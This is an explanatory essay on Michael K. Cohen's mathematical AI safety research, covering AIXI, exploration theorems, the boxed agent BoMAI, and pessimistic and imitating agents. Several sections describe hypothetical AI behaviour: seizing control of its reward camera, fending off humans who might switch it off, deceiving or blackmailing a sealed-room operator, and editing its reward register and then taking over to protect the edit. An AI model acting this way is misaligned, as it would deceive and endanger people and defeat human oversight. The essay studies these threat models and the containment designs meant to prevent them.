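# Michael K. Cohen's research on the safety of idealized general reinforcement learning agents

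## The AIXI agent and the argument that it would take control of its reward

Michael K. Cohen is a computer scientist who studies how people could keep control of artificial agents more capable than themselves. Most of his work uses mathematics to analyse what an idealized agent would have an incentive to do and to look for designs with safer incentives. He wrote his early papers with Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University in Canberra, who had defined AIXI, the best known of these idealized agents. Cohen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), supervised by Michael Osborne, develops a theory of cautious agents. He then became a postdoctoral researcher under Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists him on its *Our People* page. He also works with LawZero,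 the AI safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's profile page, *Michael Cohen*, describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley, and a LawZero paper of July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives the same affiliation.

### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent outputs an action at each step and receives an observation and a number called the reward. It has to learn from experience how its actions affect its rewards, and pick actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. An agent that acts in the real world can't be given the rules in advance, as a chess program can, because nobody has a program that simulates the real world.

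Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave this problem a formal solution that ignores the cost of computing. AIXI works with world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the whole history and the next action. AIXI considers every world-model that a computer program can calculate, and before seeing any evidence it gives each one a weight, its prior. The prior favours short programs: if the shortest program for a world-model ν is K(ν) bits long, the weight is 2 to the power −K(ν), so every extra bit halves it. The agent's overall forecast is the weighted sum of all the individual forecasts. In close to the notation of Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the mixture is

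$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

where $a_{1:t}$ stands for the actions up to step t, $e_{1:t}$ for the observations and rewards that came back, and $w_\nu$ for the prior weight. After each step Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the weights in the light of the evidence: multiply each world-model's prior weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then divide by ξ so that the weights sum to one.

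Suppose an agent has only two world-models of a lever. In the first, a pull gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and in the second, with probability 0.9. If their programs are 10 and 12 bits long, the prior weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. The agent pulls three times and gets the reward every time. The first model gave that run a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125, and the second 0.9³ = 0.729. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.100 and 0.146, and dividing by their sum gives posterior weights of about 0.41 and 0.59, so the agent now favors the model with the longer program. Its predicted probability of a reward on the next pull is 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.74.

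AIXI calculates the total future reward each possible plan would bring under each world-model, averages each plan's totals by the models' posterior weights, and follows the plan with the highest average. Plans can include responses to what the agent will see later, so an experiment that slightly reduces reward now but improves later choices scores well without a special rule favouring curiosity.

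All this depends on the prior support assumption, that the true environment is among the world-models the agent considers. For AIXI, this means that some program can compute the probabilities of the world's responses. If so, AIXI quickly learns to predict. Its mixture gives the true environment weight 2^−K, so it assigns any history at least that fraction of the history's true probability. The agent's total surprise over all time is therefore at most K bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true environment from the start. This guarantee covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so AIXI may stay wrong forever about actions it has never tried.

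No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, is computable, but its computation time is of the order of t·2^l, where t and l bound the running time and length of the programs it is meant to beat. One reason to study AIXI anyway is that some problems would remain hard even with unlimited computation. Hutter points out that it would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined that task well enough to hand it to a computer; AIXI is a proposed definition. Ebtekar and Cohen add that large neural networks are also biased towards simple explanations, which makes AIXI a plausible stand-in for advanced agents. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen argued that although nobody knows what code a future system will run, we can expect a capable system to have correct beliefs wherever it can observe the evidence, and we can work out its incentives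 from the criterion by which it picks actions. This seems right to me for very capable systems, but a poor guide to weak ones.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies this style of reasoning to the reward itself. Its example starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The magic box rules out a badly chosen goal as the cause of the outcome. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would have avoided the trouble, and here the specification is perfect.

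In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two world-models that the agent could form. In the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models assign the same probability to every past reward, so Bayesian updating leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged from the prior.

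The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the models' weights and on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box usually shows 0.7, the proximal model has a weight of 0.2, and 1,000 steps remain. If the proximal model is right, the agent could get 1 instead of 0.7 at every step, so the test's expected gain is about 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60 units of reward, while the agent loses at most 1 by spending a step on it. With a weight of one in a billion and five steps left, the expected gain is practically zero.

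If the agent runs the test, its reward matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the channel's output is what counts, because all reward reaches the agent through the channel. From then on, the best plan is reward intervention, which means taking control of the physical process that delivers the reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

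If the agent only taped a card with a 1 on it over the camera lens, people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose all later reward. A plan therefore scores well only if it also stops people from interfering. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats to the camera, and observe that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk. Raising the chance of permanent maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ is still an improvement, so the agent would always have a reason to strengthen its defences. But people need some of that energy to grow food. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, Cohen writes that such tampering would probably lead to the extinction of biological life.

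### The assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the *Hear This Idea* interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well it must guess early on what earns points, and check.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
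3. The agent's prior does not favour the distal model overwhelmingly over the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap relative to the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat a less capable opponent, here humanity, in any contest that it is possible to win.

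Cohen thinks it very likely that an agent will lose little by experimenting, and he finds it "pretty clear" that the superior player would win. He is more cautious about the assumption of rational planning, because he has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards loses a lot by experimenting, because each test uses up much of the time it cares about. His boxed agent is meant to have no way to gain lasting control.

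The assumption about the prior matters most, because it can hold for one agent and fail for another with the same learning algorithm. A chess agent would have to describe a planet, a computer and a game running on that computer to state the proximal model, while "reward comes from winning" takes very little to describe. An agent that does economically useful work among computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so the proximal model takes only a few more bits. Under AIXI's prior, thirty extra bits would reduce the model's weight to about one in a billion. Even a weight that small would not rule out the test for a very patient agent, because the value of the test grows with the number of steps ahead, and each doubling of the horizon would take one more bit to offset.

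One of the podcast's hosts suggested that designers could add those bits on purpose by covering the camera now and then during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still work in a slightly longer form, as "what the camera sees unless the button is pressed". He allowed that enough tricks of this kind might make the model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to look into the question, which is still open and concerns the argument's most important assumption.

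One objection to the assumption about winning is that other advanced systems could guard against the dangerous one. Cohen answers that if the guards also maximize reward, they have no reason to refuse an offer of maximal reward forever. His answer applies only to guards that meet the earlier assumptions too. He told the Center for AI Policy that systems that imitate human overseers would be "a completely different story".

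### Objections

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the argument's starting point in an essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". The host of *Hear This Idea* summarised the objection as saying that reward in modern training is a signal that selects among policies, and the resulting policy need not pursue it. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the dog that best performs a trick from each litter ends up with dogs that do the trick, even if none of them knows about the selection.

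Cohen replied that an agent that has to work out new tasks after training must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should be doing. Whether or not those observations are called reward, they arrive through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. When others say that a policy "just wants to win at chess", he would describe the same policy as a reward maximizer with an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about where reward comes from.

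The first reply is stronger, but it covers only agents that keep learning their goals while they act. The second is a forecast about training. AIXI pursues reward because its definition includes a step that maximizes reward, and a trained network contains no such step. Humans are a general intelligence that is hard to reconcile with the forecast, because evolution selected them for reproductive success and few of them pursue it as such. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on real lives, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm can test a policy on imagined situations. He also concedes, in the Center for AI Policy interview, that many people would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why.

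Another objection is that AIXI's formalism does not place the agent inside the world it acts on. Hutter defines the agent and environment as two machines that exchange symbols, each with a work tape the other cannot reach. A real agent, however, runs on hardware that its own actions can damage or rewrite. AIXI is also uncomputable, while its world-models are all computable, so none of them could describe a world that contained AIXI, and the prior support assumption would fail. The objection mostly doesn't affect the camera example, because a camera is outside the agent on any account, but it is stronger where the agent might edit its own code. The podcast's hosts asked why an agent would conquer the world when it could simply set its reward register to the maximum. Cohen answered that people would shut down a machine that did only this, so the agent would still need to take over to protect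 the edit. That is a sensible account of the incentives, but AIXI's formalism cannot directly represent the edit.

AIXI's behaviour can also depend heavily on its prior, which weights programs by length, and program length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and Cohen cite work by Laurent Orseau and by Jan Leike and Hutter showing that AIXI may avoid traps or fall into them depending on its prior, and that it may never learn to act optimally if it expects exploration to lose too much reward. An AIXI whose prior predicted disaster from covering the lens would leave it uncovered. The claim that AIXI would intervene in its reward therefore assumes a reasonable prior, which the theory does not define.

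In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the more basic doctrine that all goals amount to maximizing a reward signal. If they are right, AIXI is a less universal model of intelligence than Hutter supposed. Cohen's argument would then apply to fewer agents, but it would be just as strong for those that do maximize reward.

### What the argument can establish

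Cohen says that the argument moves uncertainty about the future into the assumptions. This helps because people can dispute six fairly definite statements instead of one alarming conclusion. It also shows how much confidence the conclusion requires. Someone who gave each assumption a 90 per cent chance, independently of the others, would give all six together only a 53 per cent chance of being true. The assumptions are probably positively correlated to some extent, which would raise the figure. If an agent violates one of them, this particular argument no longer applies to it, but the agent may still be unsafe.

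Later papers sometimes cite the result for more than it supports. Bengio and colleagues list it among theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". The 2022 argument is narrower and deliberately excludes short-sighted agents and chess programs. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that it identifies a category of agents and makes no claim about which ones people are likely to build. He described the chatbots of the time as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", whose strength came from imitating human text. Mathematics alone cannot establish whether a given commercial system meets the six assumptions, but it can prove that some other design violates one of them, and Cohen has spent most of his research on finding such designs.

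## Proofs about exploration and about a boxed, short-sighted agent

An agent can do permanent damage even if it has no plan to seize its reward, because it starts out ignorant and has to experiment. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can always return to any state it has left. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that, under one condition on the environment, every agent that meets a natural standard of good performance ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

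### Asymptotic optimality and Inq

The standard concerns an agent's value, which is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν, its value approaches the best value still attainable, with probability 1:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

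Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step t, and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over the agent's lifetime go to zero. Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent that destroys itself on the first step and can get no reward afterwards counts as optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) gave that example in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, which introduced Inq, the first agent known to meet the strong standard. Inq usually picks the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it takes the next step of an "expedition", a plan chosen to maximize what it expects to learn about its environment. It measures this expected learning by the KL divergence, or how far one probability distribution departs from another, between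 its posterior after the expedition and its posterior before. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The information it expects to gain from any expedition therefore shrinks to zero, and so does its probability of exploring. By then Inq can accurately predict the results of any plan of a given length, so it can pick the best one. The proof requires that Inq not become ever more farsighted.

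Simpler exploration methods fail in such general environments. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and some effect appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so on average the agent would examine the effect only once in its entire life.

### Why a thorough explorer comes to harm

The theorem requires the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. This means that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, though moments of maximal reward are still possible.

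In their "Try Everything" lemma, Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan, of any length, infinitely often from any recognizable situation that keeps coming up. For example, suppose an agent presses a red button twice and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Its history would be the same in a second environment that is identical to the true one except that a third press brings maximal reward forever. This second environment is computable if the true one is. In it, the best attainable value is 1 at every opportunity to press, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

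If one of those plans has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts, and about 0.004 per cent of surviving 1,000. Over infinitely many attempts the chance is zero, so the agent can survive only if the opportunities stop arising. The full theorem covers any event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some plan would have a fixed chance of causing it. The paper compares an agent whose own destruction has become inaccessible to a patient whose hospital has taken away the pens, and calls such an agent incapacitated.

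The event can be anything, including a catastrophe for people. In the discussion under his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen explained that he would not let an agent explore by itself because it would have to try killing everyone, in case that was "a weird cheat code".

The word "incapacitated" is rather stronger than the mathematical result. Destruction also becomes inaccessible if people put the agent behind a fence that never fails, and few would call that agent incapacitated. The paper acknowledges that an event can become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons". The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, and it applies only to asymptotically optimal agents. AIXI is not one, since it may stop exploring.

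A small example shows how this happens. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability one half to the switch never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for the first action. After a failure at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying and never discovers a switch that comes at step 200. Missing the switch seems acceptable if avoiding exploration keeps the agent alive, and the theorem is best read as an argument against requiring asymptotic optimality in dangerous environments.

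### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed a lower standard and an agent, Mentee, that meets it. Mentee never experiments on its own. It sometimes defers to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that picks actions for it. The more information Mentee expects to gain about its environment and the mentor's behavior, the more likely it is to defer. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but must avoid the actions the designers fear.

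Two theorems hold under the prior support assumption, which here covers the mentor's policy as well as the environment. With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's. The argument resembles the one for Inq. Once the mentor has nothing more to teach, Mentee can predict how much reward it would get by acting as the mentor would, and it switches to doing so if its own plans persistently yield less.

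Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor, and more than Inq and two weakly optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

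The comparison was uneven because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. Still, it shows that a learner can outperform a weak mentor while asking for help fairly rarely, at least in a world simple enough for its hypotheses to cover.

Mentee is safe only in how it explores. When it pursues reward according to its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap that it has misjudged. It also plans well beyond the next few steps, so a sufficiently advanced Mentee would have the usual incentive for reward intervention. The performance theorem does not rule this out, because an agent that had seized control of its reward would easily get as much reward as its mentor.

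### BoMAI's sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a mentor with a setup meant to remove that incentive. Their agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining step and the episode ends before the door opens. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

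BoMAI plans only for the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until all of that reward has been given, so a takeover would come too late to increase it.

The room has to block every channel of information while the door is shut. The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a Faraday cage around the outside. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and his coauthors also consider signals sent by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss them because a person blocks only about one neutrino every few years. They think a large company could afford the room.

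At the start of episode i, BoMAI works out the information it expects to gain if a mentor, who is not the operator, controls the whole episode. It hands over control with probability

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the expected information gain and η is a constant set by the designers. Otherwise it takes the single most probable world-model, unlike AIXI, which averages over all of them, and follows the plan that this model ranks highest for the episode.

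The limited exploration theorem puts a bound on the mentor's involvement:

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{i} p_i^2 \ \le\ \frac{\eta \, \mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator is the product of the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. BoMAI explores with probability $p_i$, and when it explores it expects to learn at least $p_i/\eta$. It therefore expects to learn at least $p_i^2/\eta$ per episode, and the total over all episodes cannot exceed what there is to learn.

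The bound is finite but can be enormous. If the true environment had a prior weight of 2^−1000, the bound would contain a factor of 2^1000. It also allows infinitely many exploratory episodes. If the probability of exploring in episode i were 1/i^0.6, for example, the squared probabilities would have a finite sum, but the mentor would handle about 630 of the first million episodes, and the count would grow without limit. Cohen and his coauthors suggest dismissing the mentor once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, which gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

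Another theorem states that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and his coauthors call this human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, because it would draw every available conclusion from its observations, but they present this as speculation.

### The stored reward and the memory penalty

The computer has to store each reward somewhere, and someone could alter the stored number later. This raises the same problem as the magic box and its camera. In one world-model, reward might be the number that the operator enters, and in another, the number that a memory cell ends up holding. Sealing the room doesn't prevent the agent from believing the second model, and an agent that believed it could plan to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that eventually overwrites the cell.

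Cohen and colleagues tried to use the prior to rule out world-models in which BoMAI's rewards depend on what its actions cause in the outside world. They represent each world-model as a program with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Each extra cell of episode memory multiplies the model's prior weight by a fixed factor below 1, called the memory penalty. If the rewards depend on outside events, the program has to simulate those events within the limited memory before it can output the rewards. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can leave the simulation until the episode is over.

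A world-model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign needs more episode memory than the true one.

The safety proof adds two facts to this assumption. First, BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about the consequences of BoMAI's behaviour. Second, a harsh enough memory penalty eventually excludes models that use more memory than the true one, with probability close to 1. Suppose the models that use more memory start with a combined weight one thousandth of the true model's. To overtake it, they would have to assign the observed history a thousand times the probability that the true model does, and the chance that they do so infinitely often is at most one in a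 thousand. So in the long run BoMAI's model is accurate and uses no more memory than the true one, and by the assumption such a model must be benign. This is the eventual benignity theorem: as the penalty factor approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI's model is benign from some episode onwards approaches 1.

Nobody can calculate how harsh the penalty has to be, because that depends on the prior weight of the true environment. A penalty harsh enough to make BoMAI safe in the limit can also delay its approach to that limit by a very long time. For example, if the true model needs a billion cells and each cell divides its weight by a thousand, the penalty lowers that weight by about ten billion bits relative to a model that needs none.

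The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), completely defines the prior, part of which the earlier paper had left open. It counts a program's internal states as memory too, and proves that the prior has finite entropy, which the exploration theorem requires. It also weakens a remark about how fast exploration declines, so that it covers only the expected probability of exploring.

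### How far the result can be trusted

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks on OpenAI Gym's public leaderboard, the authors found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's largest layer as a stand-in for memory and the number of variables in the task's state as a stand-in for size. The width rose from 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a robot with 24 variables walking over difficult ground. However, the same robot needed only 400 on easier ground, and a car with 2 variables needed more than the pendulum did.

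Hobbyists' choices of network are weak evidence of the least memory a task requires, and many of these networks choose actions without predicting an environment. The relevant comparison is between one environment and a larger one that contains it, and the authors had found no data on that. They explicitly do not claim to settle the matter. An approximate model could also use less memory on the room and more on the world outside. The assumption rules this out beyond a certain accuracy, which is plausible but unproved.

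A more serious weakness is that the theorem permits any finite number of dangerous episodes first. The authors reply that BoMAI would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. Mentors could teach it this through repetition. This expectation about the order of learning is sensible, but the authors admit that it is not a proof.

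Critics raised this point in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where Cohen paid prizes for good comments on an early draft. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought safety in the limit was easier to achieve than Cohen suggested, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong beforehand. One commenter argued that the theorem did not need a special treatment of memory, because whenever BoMAI acted on a false belief about tampering, its prediction would fail and the belief would lose weight, so this could happen only finitely often. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that did not depend on BoMAI trying dangerous things and learning from the results. The commenter was not convinced that the draft achieved this, since other features of the computer could cause the same problem as its memory.

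Cohen changed the prior in response to another of Christiano's comments, and later replaced it with the memory penalty. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, for observing that a short program might simulate aliens who predict accurately. BoMAI could come to rely on such a program's predictions, which could then mislead it. The published theorem excludes these programs only if they need more episode memory than the true model of the environment.

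Wei Dai objected to the draft's use of "benign" for an agent that would hack the operator's mind if it could, and Cohen used "unambitious" in the later title. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only as far as the operator can tell. Wei Dai pointed out that if an operator asks whether their symptoms need emergency treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end its reward. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.

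Cohen and colleagues think people can safely fix deception by trial and error. After discovering a bad answer, for instance, people could ask BoMAI in a new episode for the best case against its next proposal. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside its box unless it gets high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by going home and doing nothing. This works if the operator knows he is being used. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that he might serve as BoMAI's agent "unknowingly", in which case he would see no reason to stop.

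Christiano mainly doubted that the agent would be useful enough. He thought people who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that once an agent has no incentive to affect the outside world, people can safely adjust the setup until its answers improve. The journal version describes two such adjustments. One puts two agents in the same room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces BoMAI's reward with a score for how well its text helps the operator predict real events. BoMAI forecasts those events using a model in which its actions can't affect them, so it has no reason to rig them. It would still need the sealed room, because without it the best way to improve the score would be to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

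## Proofs about cautious agents and imitating agents

BoMAI's safety proof depends on a sealed room and an agent that optimizes only for the current episode. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that needs neither restriction. It plans over the long term in an ordinary environment, and its caution comes from how it handles its own uncertainty.

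### The pessimistic agent

The designers choose a pessimism level β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. A plan's pessimistic value is the lowest expected reward that any of these leading models predicts for it. The agent follows the plan with the highest pessimistic value:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

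Suppose three world-models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar plan has a value of 0.6 in all of them, while a novel plan has a value of 0.9 in the first and third but 0.1 in the second. AIXI averages the novel plan's values to 0.66 and chooses it. An agent with β = 0.85 considers only the first two models, finds that the novel plan's worst-case value is 0.1, and chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.5 it would consider only the first model and choose the novel plan.

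An agent this reluctant to try new things would learn little, and exploring alone is dangerous, so it has a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct. The agent defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds the pessimistic value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin, or if that pessimistic value is zero. The designers must keep the actual rewards above some small positive number so that the second case occurs only finitely often.

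Under the same assumptions as Mentee, this agent is also guaranteed to defer to its mentor less and less often over time and, in the limit, to do at least as well as the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also sketch why pessimism should discourage reward intervention. In the camera example, 1,000 steps remain and the box shows 0.7. If the agent leaves the lens alone, the distal and proximal models both predict a total of 700. If it covers the lens as a test, the proximal model predicts nearly 1,000, but the distal model predicts about 699. Because the test lowers the worst-case prediction, a pessimistic agent with both models in its leading set never runs it. They present this argument as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter. The argument fails if the distal model has so little weight that it drops out of the leading set.

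### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to tell whether E has happened, and a class of world-models rich enough to include that computation. They do not have to define E or be able to recognize it.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model and the true one assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights, c, stays constant. If the true model's prior weight is w, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls to w/k is at most 1/k.

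The leading models cover more than β of the posterior, so the models left out share less than 1 − β. A zero-reward model with more weight than that must therefore be among the leading ones. Any plan that would cause E at once then has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other plan has a positive value, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the agent defers to the mentor. Either way, it does not cause E itself. Putting the steps together gives

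$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, then cw is 0.00001. A pessimism level of 0.9999999 makes the fraction 0.01, so the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 99 per cent. At a level of 0.95 the fraction is 5,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The guarantee requires far more pessimism for complex events. Under a prior like AIXI's, c = 0.001 means that the zero-reward model's program is about 10 bits longer than the true model's. Cohen's 2020 forum post of the same title gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which would surely take many more bits to describe. If it took 1,000 bits, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻³⁰⁵ for the same guarantee. Long practice under the mentor could raise w, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, but not c, because the evidence supports both models equally.

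This makes it hard to make the agent both safe and useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain. But with the weights above, a level of 0.99 gives no guarantee. In the forum post, Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level where people could be confident of its safety. In a comment there, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly doubted that one method could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

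The theorem covers only the action that immediately brings E about. Starting a process that will probably lead to E later counts as a separate event, which may be too complex for the agent's class of world-models.

A small example in the paper shows another gap. The mentor flips a fair coin at every step to choose between "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor. They proved that at every pessimism level, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer testing whether the coin is fair will eventually be 99 per cent sure that it isn't, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. The precedent theorem still holds, because it doesn't rule out events that the mentor's own move completes. At a high enough pessimism level, the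 flip that convinces the observer will almost certainly be the mentor's. This is harmless in the example, but in principle an agent could steer into a situation where an innocent move by its mentor completes a catastrophe.

A mentor can also be wrong. On the Effective Altruism Forum page *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Rubi Hudson objected that the system is only as safe as its mentor. Cohen agreed that a mentor who killed everyone would make the combined system deadly, but did not think this counted against the design. His answer is reasonable for catastrophes that take elaborate planning, since a mentor can avoid those without being able to recognize them. It is weaker for harm that people cause through ordinary mistakes.

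Finally, the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of world-models. Cohen has suggested replacing the search for the worst case with an adversary that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels* (Cohen, Daulton and Osborne, 2022) addresses the related problem of estimating uncertainty with less computation. It speeds up one standard statistical method, so that computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, rather than roughly with its cube.

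### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same kind of caution to an agent that has no reward and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. This imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator. A model is a leading model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

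For example, suppose one leading model gives the demonstrator a 0.7 probability of stopping and a 0.3 probability of going, while another gives each action 0.5. The imitator stops with probability 0.5, goes with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

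Earlier theory covered only environments that restart, where a learner can return to the same situations after a mistake and collect more data. Without restarts, a single mistake can put the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples to copy and is likely to make more mistakes. Mistakes can compound even in environments that restart. One of the earlier bounds that Cohen and colleagues review grows with the square of an episode's length, so a 1 per cent error rate over 100 steps allows a mistake at every step. In an environment that never restarts, it isn't enough for errors to vanish eventually, because the effects of early ones may be permanent.

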